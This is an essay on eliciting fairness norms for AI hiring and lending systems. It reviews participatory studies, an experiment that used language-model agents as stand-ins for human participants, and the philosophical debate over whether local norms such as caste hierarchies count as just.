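The software could not accept criteria that excluded a characteristic or limited the model's overall errors. By Luo and colleagues' counts, about 13 of the 47 criteria were of these kinds, and the researchers had to program them during the sessions. In the matching study, the researchers left four of the 30 recruits out of the analysis because those four thought of fairness as lending to people who could afford to repay, rather than as equal outcomes. This was reasonable because the study was about outcomes, but a firm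 that did the same would be excluding people because of how they understood fairness.

Staff at Kiva, an American nonprofit, also had concerns that a group metric would miss. Kiva's website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries, and its software recommends loans to lenders. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees for *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*.

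Some of the employees' concerns were about distribution, such as whether loans from some countries take longer to attract funding. Others were about how the site treats borrowers. For example, a clear photograph of a smiling face attracts lenders, which puts borrowers who can't take a good picture at a disadvantage. The employees also disagreed about procedure. Some wanted Kiva to promote loans that were running out of time, while one worried about "playing God" and preferred to give lenders better search tools.

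One suggestion came close to a usable constraint. An employee compared the site to a farmers' market that rotates its sellers so that each gets a turn at the best stall. Software could rotate loans in the same way and count how long each one spent at the top of the page. Each workshop also agreed on three things to measure, but nobody could say how to combine them or how improving one would affect the others.

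The study included no borrowers, lenders or local organisations that arrange the loans. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and expected practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties in reaching borrowers around the world. The employees knew a lot about these people, but they also had the organisation's interests in mind. Several argued that retaining lenders helps borrowers because it brings in more money. That may be true, but a borrower whose loan never reached the front page might not call it fair. The researchers plan to build Kiva a dashboard of these measures, which would inform the staff's decisions but not constrain the software.

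### Agreement by adding metrics

In the negotiation study, Luo and colleagues deliberately made agreement difficult by putting people with similar preferences into different teams and asking for unanimous decisions. One team used majority votes to shorten the list, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. In another, members took turns explaining their choices, but nobody changed their mind. In the third, two members dominated the debate.

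All three teams ended up keeping both conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Two would apply them in that order (one of these also added consistency), and the third would reverse it. It's encouraging that people with different views found something they could all accept. But the teams reached agreement mostly by adding metrics, and left an engineer to find out what would be lost by combining them.

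In the study where people wrote their own criteria, everyone who combined metrics required all of them to hold at once. This can force a firm to hire unqualified people over qualified ones. Suppose the firm with 30 places had to satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Demographic parity gives 20 places to group A and ten to group B. If all 20 people hired from group A are qualified, the firm has hired 40% of that group's qualified applicants. Equal opportunity then requires it to hire the same share of group B's ten qualified applicants, which is four. The firm must fill group B's other six places with unqualified people, while turning away 36 qualified applicants across the two groups. Someone who asked for both metrics might well withdraw the request after seeing this.

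People also disagreed about how large a gap to allow. In the negotiation study, their limits for differences between groups ranged from zero to 30 percentage points and averaged about nine. When the firm gives 25 places to group A and five to group B, the selection rates differ by 15 points. Only three of the 18 people set a limit that would allow that gap, though they were thinking about loans, not jobs. In the matching study, the average limits for the most popular pairings were between 3% and 6%, much stricter than the 10% or 20% that practitioners often allow. Participants didn't have to give anything up to meet the limits they set.

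There is less evidence on whether people stick to their answers. Ten of the 26 people in the matching study changed their priorities during the session, usually by moving a single characteristic up or down. This suggests their views were fairly steady but still forming. None of the three studies repeated its questions to the same people months later, so a firm can't tell how long a constraint based on people's answers would stay valid.

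### The cost, and language models as a substitute

Careful elicitation is slow. One-to-one sessions of 110 minutes with 1,000 people would take more than 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one researcher, and would cover one type of decision in one place. Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't scale. The online loan experiment took much less time per person, but its participants got no tutoring, and half of those who made changes worsened the ratio.

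A company might therefore be tempted to ask a language model to play the part of local people. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating a well-known experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer with AI agents instead of students. In the original, groups of five students from Poland, Canada and the United States chose a principle for distributing income. The students didn't know which income they would get, and unless they agreed unanimously, chance decided their payment. The AI agents took turns to speak and then voted.

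Most groups of both kinds chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The researchers then varied the models and the language in which they described the agents' characters. The table shows how many groups chose this principle, how many preferred to maximise the lowest income, and how many couldn't agree. The few remaining groups chose other principles.

| Who took part | Groups | High average with a minimum | Highest possible minimum | No agreement |
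|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| AI agents, main experiment | 33 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| American models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Agents described in English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents described in Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Agents described in Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 15 |

In the main experiment, the agents agreed with each other more than the students did. A designer who relied on them would underestimate how much people disagree, which is one of the main things elicitation is supposed to reveal. The results also varied by model. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest possible minimum, compared with 4 of 33 with American models, so a company could change what it reports as the community's view of the worst-off by switching suppliers.

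The experiment can't show that the effect of language reflects cultural knowledge, because Deck and colleagues had no matching groups of Spanish or Mandarin speakers to compare the agents with. Nobody knows whether real Spanish speakers would have failed to agree as often as the agents did. The experiment also concerned incomes, not fairness metrics. Language models could still help researchers find confusing questions before a survey, but they can't supply the legitimacy that comes from people taking part.

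### When the decisions are real

In all these studies, the participants' answers had no effect on anyone's loan. Amsterdam, by contrast, consulted people about a system the city meant to use. In 2025, MIT Technology Review and its partners reported on the city's attempt to build Smart Check, a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits and their advocates, was consulted and objected to the system itself, not to a particular metric.

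The city went ahead with a trial. Its developers had found that an early version of the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, and had reduced the gap by reweighting the data. In the trial, on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city dropped the project in 2023. The council had given a clear answer, and the city could have acted on it at once by not building the model.

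In Indonesia, a community's judgement did decide who got help. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing poor households for a cash payment in 640 villages. In some villages, a formula estimated each household's spending from its possessions. In others, the villagers met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. A third set combined the two methods.

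The researchers defined poverty as living on less than the equivalent of two dollars per person a day. By that measure, the villagers were somewhat worse than the formula at identifying the poor, but the difference was too small to have much effect on poverty under a typical programme. Alatas and colleagues found that favouritism by village leaders towards their friends didn't explain the result. The villagers seemed to define poverty differently. According to the 2010 working paper, their selections matched how individual villagers ranked one another, and how people rated themselves, more closely than they matched household spending. People were also more satisfied with the results when the community had chosen.

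This may be the most useful finding for a designer, because equal opportunity depends on a label for who deserves the good outcome. If a village and a ministry disagree about who is poor, they can apply equal opportunity to the same households and disagree about whether a system is fair.

Village meetings rely on neighbours knowing each other well enough to rank each other, so they wouldn't work for 10,000 strangers applying for jobs in Mumbai. There are also ways to use what people know about their own lives without asking them. In a later experiment in 600 Indonesian villages, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested self-targeting, in which households decide whether to apply. This reached poorer people than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost.

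The trial in Indonesian villages came closest to putting a non-Western community's idea of fairness into practice, but it produced only a list of households for each village. None of the trials turned such a community's values into a fairness constraint in a working AI system.

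## Whose norms count when local norms are unjust or disputed

The Indonesian villagers ranked their neighbours from richest to poorest so that the poorest would get help, and most outsiders would approve of software that did the same. Other communities rank their neighbours by caste or sex. A lender or employer that copied those norms would automate an injustice, and the people who explained the norms to its engineers might well be those who benefit from them.

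### Walzer's Indian village

In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer described a hard case for his own theory, an Indian village that divides its harvest by caste. Everyone has a claim on the common heap of grain and nobody bargains over it, but the shares are very unequal. Caste also determines people's work, education and standing, and a religious doctrine justifies the whole arrangement. Walzer thought that if the villagers really accept the doctrine, dividing the grain by caste is just in that village. A visitor may try to convince them that people are born equal, he thought, but would act unjustly by overriding what they believe.

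On Walzer's account, software would be fair if it divided the grain by caste and unfair if it divided it equally. In *Local Justice*, a review of Walzer's book, Scanlon noted that Walzer denies only that principles of justice can apply to people who reject them; other moral principles might. A designer could therefore still call the village cruel, but could not refuse to write the caste-based software on grounds of justice.

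Dworkin made two objections to Walzer's theory in an April 1983 review in The New York Review of Books. First, people who argue about how to distribute something have no shared understanding of it to consult, so the theory gives no answer when they most need one. Second, a society that does agree can still be wrong. Dworkin wrote that "justice is our critic not our mirror", and he thought the practice of asking whether settled arrangements are fair was more fundamental than any of the traditions Walzer described.

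Dworkin also noticed that Walzer would not let a caste society reserve civil service posts for the higher castes, because Walzer thought such posts should go by merit. Dworkin saw no basis for this rule in the society's own conventions, and concluded that Walzer was relying on fixed ideas about what each good must mean. Walzer denied this in his letter to The New York Review of Books, saying that anyone who wants to know what a post means in a particular society has to investigate.

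### Whether the villagers agree

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin doubted that people in such a society share an understanding. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she argued that where one group dominates every part of life, the supposedly shared beliefs are mostly that group's own. The more complete the domination, the less likely anyone is to hear an objection. Walzer's test would therefore work worst in the societies that most need criticism. Okin saw gender as a similar case, since people are born into it and it affects their work, income and power together. She thought Walzer's rule against using one good to gain another could help women, but she found it at odds with his reliance on shared meanings.

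B. R. Ambedkar had attacked caste from inside India half a century earlier. He was a Dalit lawyer who later chaired the committee that drafted the country's constitution. A society of upper-caste reformers invited him to address its 1936 conference in Lahore, then asked him to change his text. He refused, the organisers cancelled the event, and he published the speech himself as *The Annihilation of Caste* (Ambedkar, 1936). In it, he answered people who defended caste as a division of labour. He wrote that caste goes beyond the division of labour found in every civilised society, because it also sorts the labourers by birth into sealed and ranked groups, whatever their abilities. He added that caste causes unemployment, because people can't move to another occupation when demand for their own work falls.

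Ambedkar didn't think agreement about caste deserved much deference. In a passage reprinted in The Wire's *The Annihilation of Caste Requires Dismantling Hinduism's Code of Ordinances*, he cited religious texts under which Hindus must obey scripture on such matters and are forbidden to test it by reason. People who are forbidden to question a doctrine haven't accepted it in the sense that Walzer's argument depends on.

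Gandhi replied in print the same year. He condemned untouchability but defended an ideal order in which people follow their ancestral calling and every calling has equal status. Both men could claim to speak for India, so an engineer who wanted to respect Indian values on hiring would have had to choose between their views.

Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, explains why dissenters are a problem for Walzer. Some dissenters accept their society's values but dispute what those values require. If the values allow such different readings, they are too vague to settle who should get a job or a hospital bed. Other dissenters reject the values altogether, and Walzer can give them no reason to comply except that most people disagree with them. Kelly thinks he ends up treating a democratic majority's view as the society's view, which she finds morally arbitrary because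 the minority may have good reason to reject that view.

### Outside opinions and lowered expectations

The economist Amartya Sen would let people from elsewhere join debates about local norms. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who may come from anywhere. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Greece, which even the philosophers of Athens accepted because it was the custom. For Sen, outsiders contribute reasons and comparisons that locals may never have come across and then have to answer, but outsiders get no vote. He applies this to rich countries too, and disagrees with American judges who see no point in considering what foreign courts think.

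Ambedkar's speech shows how hard it is to separate local opinion from outside opinion. His account of democracy as a way of living together and sharing experience came from the American philosopher John Dewey, who had taught him in New York. Bhabha similarly argues in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, a reply to a later essay by Okin, that for many formerly colonised peoples liberalism isn't simply a foreign value.

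The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worries about people who have stopped objecting. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them to the better job of moulding bricks. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum calls such attitudes adaptive preferences, meaning that people have reduced what they want to what they can get. Sen had earlier cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group.

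This is a problem for anyone who elicits fairness constraints. If women like Jayamma sat on a panel and compared a male brick carrier with a female one, they might say the kiln could treat the two differently, and the software would impose no constraint. Nussbaum's remedy is a list of things every government should guarantee, whatever people have learned to expect. The list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others.

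But a firm could easily abuse her diagnosis by dismissing any answer it disliked as a product of deprivation. Privileged people also adapt, and come to see their advantages as normal. As a check, the designer could tell the panel what women earn at other kilns, let the members talk among themselves, and then ask again. If their answers stayed the same, the designer would have less reason to set them aside.

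### Walzer's answer

In his 1983 letter, Walzer complained that Dworkin had given a very partial account of his views on caste, but he left the subject for another occasion. *Spheres of Justice* already contained part of an answer. Walzer wrote there that if members of the lower castes were indignant about their treatment, it would be important to find the principles behind their indignation, because those principles are also part of the village's justice. A doctrine counts only if people share it, and their silence doesn't prove that they do.

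Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, expected critics to find grounds for criticism within their own society because rulers seldom admit that they rule for their own benefit. They claim to serve everyone, and a critic can hold them to that claim. He wanted critics to stand at the edge of their society instead of far above it, partly because people rarely listen to strangers. He also accepted a minimal morality of prohibitions found in almost every society, and compared it to a hotel room, which gives people shelter but not a home. Kelly's examples from Walzer's later work include bans on torture and arbitrary arrest.

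So Walzer never meant anyone to copy whatever the village headman says, which answers part of Okin's objection. But his method still depends on somebody being able to hear the lower castes. He also still has to accept unequal shares in one case, when a village's poorest members sincerely believe they deserve less. The widows near Calcutta suggest that people can be sincere about their own situation and badly mistaken. Reiner, who supports Walzer's approach, still expects to find deep agreement beneath today's political quarrels, although the sociologist Steven Lukes, in a chapter of the same 2025 collection, asks whether such shared understandings survive.

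### Who speaks for a local norm

A company that wants to follow "Indian values" has to rely on somebody's account of them, and whose account it accepts can shift several jobs from one group to another. In the earlier example of 30 places and 150 applicants, group B gets 12 places if the law reserves 40% for it. If the applicants vote and everyone votes in their own group's interest, group A's 100 members outvote group B's 50 and can choose equal opportunity, which gives group B five. Group B on its own would ask for quantitative parity and get 15. Local experts might refuse to name a number until they knew why so few of group B's members were qualified.

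National law is public and fairly precise, and companies have to obey it anyway, but it can change quickly. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aims to end disparate-impact liability. Under that doctrine, an employer can break the law by using a test that excludes one group far more than another, even if nobody intended it. The order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the four-fifths guidelines follows the same policy. However, an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue on that basis. A designer who looks to American law for a norm will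 therefore find that the statute and the agencies' policy differ.

Legislators can also leave people out of a protected group. India's quotas for Scheduled Castes are open to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, but not to Dalits who are Christian or Muslim. If a designer used the official list to label groups in the data, the software would not classify those people as Dalits, even if their neighbours and employers treated them as Dalits.

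A country can be badly divided, so majority opinion may be a less fair guide than it might seem. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, analysed online responses from 1,193 Americans. About half read about an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview, and the others about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Some participants learned that the algorithm treated similar people alike, whatever their group. Others learned that it preferred members of historically marginalised groups to similar people from other groups, which the researchers call an affirmative algorithm, or that it preferred the historically privileged. A control group was not told how the algorithm treated different groups. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how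 much they trusted and supported it.

Liberals and conservatives both rated equal treatment well and favouring the privileged badly, but they disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail study, ratings divided most clearly by race. White participants rated the affirmative algorithm as badly as favouring the privileged, while everyone else rated it about as well as equal treatment.

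The same division would affect the 150 applicants, because demographic parity favours group B's qualified members over group A's, as the affirmative algorithm does. Some of the disagreement seems to be about facts, since liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, and women or LGBTQ people, as marginalised. But telling some participants about historical discrimination didn't measurably change their ratings. The sample leaned slightly liberal, and the differences by politics and race were small, but the study still shows that a designer who reported what "Americans" think of affirmative algorithms would misdescribe many of them.

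Agreement among a large majority wouldn't settle whose norms count either. Kelly imagines a majority voting to strip an unpopular minority of its citizenship. Walzer's own account of ancient Athens raises a similar difficulty. He said the city's resident foreigners lived under "a band of citizen-tyrants", yet he found no clear grounds in Greek ideas of citizenship for making them citizens.

The groups most affected know the most about the harm, but someone has to decide which of their members to ask. In a later essay on group rights, Okin suggested that younger women who had not been co-opted should take part in negotiations about their group. Bhabha thought this sounded like "divide and rule". The better-placed part of a disadvantaged group may also speak for the rest. When OBC applicants took nine of group B's ten jobs and Dalits took one, an OBC spokesman would have had little reason to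 object. Good will doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the loan experiment, half of those who adjusted the model widened the gap between foreigners and citizens.

Unlike a vote, local experts can explain why a gap exists. They are also easy to find, but the people a company can easily find tend to come from privileged families. Even sympathetic experts have limits. For example, the organisers who tried to edit Ambedkar's speech were committed opponents of caste.

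No one source, whether the law, experts, polls or the affected groups, can establish that a norm is shared. The law determines what a company may do, and experts can explain how the situation arose. But if the affected groups object, the company should treat the norm as disputed even when the law and the polls support it. The company can then no longer justify its constraint by saying that it is the local custom, though the objectors don't automatically get their way.

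### A minimum of rights with local choice above it

As a compromise, many people in this debate would require every AI system to respect a minimum of human rights, which much of the world already accepts, and let each society choose its own norms beyond that. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe human rights as this kind of baseline. According to Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women*, governments at the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing agreed, after much dispute, that states must protect all human rights whatever their cultural systems.

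Walzer and Kelly disagree about what gives the minimum its authority. For Walzer, it is just what different moralities happen to have in common. Kelly thinks that is too weak, because agreement among societies doesn't justify what they agree on. An overlap would also shrink whenever one society dropped out, and the people there would lose their protection when they most needed it. She would base the minimum on terms that every society could accept if each were seeking terms fair to the others. A rule that ranks people at birth would be hard to defend in that way to those at the bottom.

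Kelly's examples of falling below the minimum are extreme, such as denying part of a population political representation or allowing a famine among the government's opponents. She is writing about foreign intervention, and a biased hiring system is far less serious than these cases. But a company deciding what to build needs only a reason not to take part in a wrong, which is much easier to find than a reason to interfere in another country.

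Suppose group A consists of men and group B of women, all applying for sales jobs. The firm counts applicants as qualified if they would meet its sales target in their first year. Fifty of the 100 men would meet it, but only ten of the 50 women would, because many customers prefer to buy from men. Without that preference, another 15 women would meet the target. The firm decides to respect its customers' norm, so it keeps its definition of "qualified" and applies equal opportunity on that basis. Men get 25 places and women get five.

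The minimum settles much of this case. The UN Human Rights Committee requires reasonable and objective criteria for treating people differently, and other people's prejudice is unlikely to qualify. In *Fernandez v. Wynn Oil* (1981), an American appeals court similarly refused to accept that South American clients' reluctance to deal with a woman could make being male a genuine job requirement, although the woman lost her case for other reasons. If the firm corrects the label, 50 men and 25 women count as qualified, and equal opportunity gives men 20 places and women ten. Demographic parity now gives the same result, because half of each group is qualified, so correcting the label also removes the conflict between the two metrics.

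The firm would still have to estimate how many women its customers were holding back, and the minimum doesn't determine who should bear the lost sales. The minimum is also less clear when patients want a nurse of their own sex for intimate care, because that preference protects privacy.

Suppose a village lender charges Dalits higher interest because they are Dalits, and everyone in the village, including the Dalits, says this is normal. Under Walzer's theory, the practice might have to count as just. The compromise prohibits it whatever the villagers say, and a designer should not train a model to reproduce it.

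The answer is less definite if the lender ignores caste but lends only to people with a guarantor who owns land. Suppose 100 Dalits and 100 others apply, and 20 of the Dalits and 80 of the others have such a guarantor. The Dalits' approval rate is then a quarter of the others'. Suppose too that 95% of borrowers with a guarantor repay, compared with 90% of those without one. Whether that difference justifies the exclusion is a matter of judgement, because the right to non-discrimination doesn't specify how large it must be. One community might accept the rule, while another might prefer to drop it and charge everyone slightly more interest to cover the losses. A harder case is a savings club whose members all belong to one poor caste and lend only to each other. It excludes people by caste, but its members may have founded it because the banks turned them away.

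The minimum leaves most of the decision about a lawful quota to local choice. It permits a public employer to reserve 12 of the 30 places for group B if this corrects real discrimination and lasts no longer than necessary, but it doesn't normally require a quota or determine whether 12 places are better than ten. Countries can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Lima and colleagues think an algorithm that prefers marginalised candidates would probably be illegal in the United States, after recent decisions against affirmative action in university admissions, but might be lawful in the EU, where the law gives more weight to past disadvantage.

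People who share a tradition can disagree just as sharply. Walzer thought that quotas in American university admissions violated the rights of other candidates. Dworkin replied that no fixed set of qualities entitles anyone to a place regardless of what else a society needs from its doctors. A human rights minimum does not settle their disagreement, but it lets people outside a quota ask for a justification. A Christian Dalit can demand a reasonable and objective ground for a rule that depends on religion, and a rejected member of group A can demand evidence that the quota is still needed.

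### Who would interpret the minimum

Someone has to decide in each of these cases whether a reason is good enough. National courts are the obvious choice because they know the society and can enforce their decisions, but a court may share the prejudice in question or be unable to overrule a government that does.

International bodies are more independent but have much less power. In 2002 the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination concluded that the treaty's ban on discrimination by descent covers caste. India has long rejected that reading, although its own constitution forbids caste discrimination. If the treaty doesn't cover caste, the committee may not examine India's record on it.

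In *Achieving Global and Local Justice*, published in Dissent, Walzer observed that no global agent of justice has widely recognised legitimacy, and that people with different ways of life might not understand a single account of justice in the same way. But he insisted that critics of mass poverty and illness can't accept cultural difference as an excuse. His position supports a minimum standard but doesn't identify who should interpret it.

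The company that builds or buys an AI system is often the first to interpret what human rights require. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat states as the main bearers of human rights duties but hold that technology companies also have duties, which good intentions aren't enough to fulfil. Campaigners can challenge a government's policies through submissions to the UN's Universal Periodic Review, but that process examines states, not companies. A job applicant with a complaint about a company's software would usually have to go to a local court or regulator.

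A company should at least not let the people who profit from a norm decide whether it is acceptable. That rules out the sales manager as judge of his customers' preference and the lender as judge of the guarantor rule. The company could also publish its reason for each constraint and let people appeal to someone outside the firm. A Dalit applicant refused a loan for lack of a guarantor would then know what to dispute and where to take the complaint.
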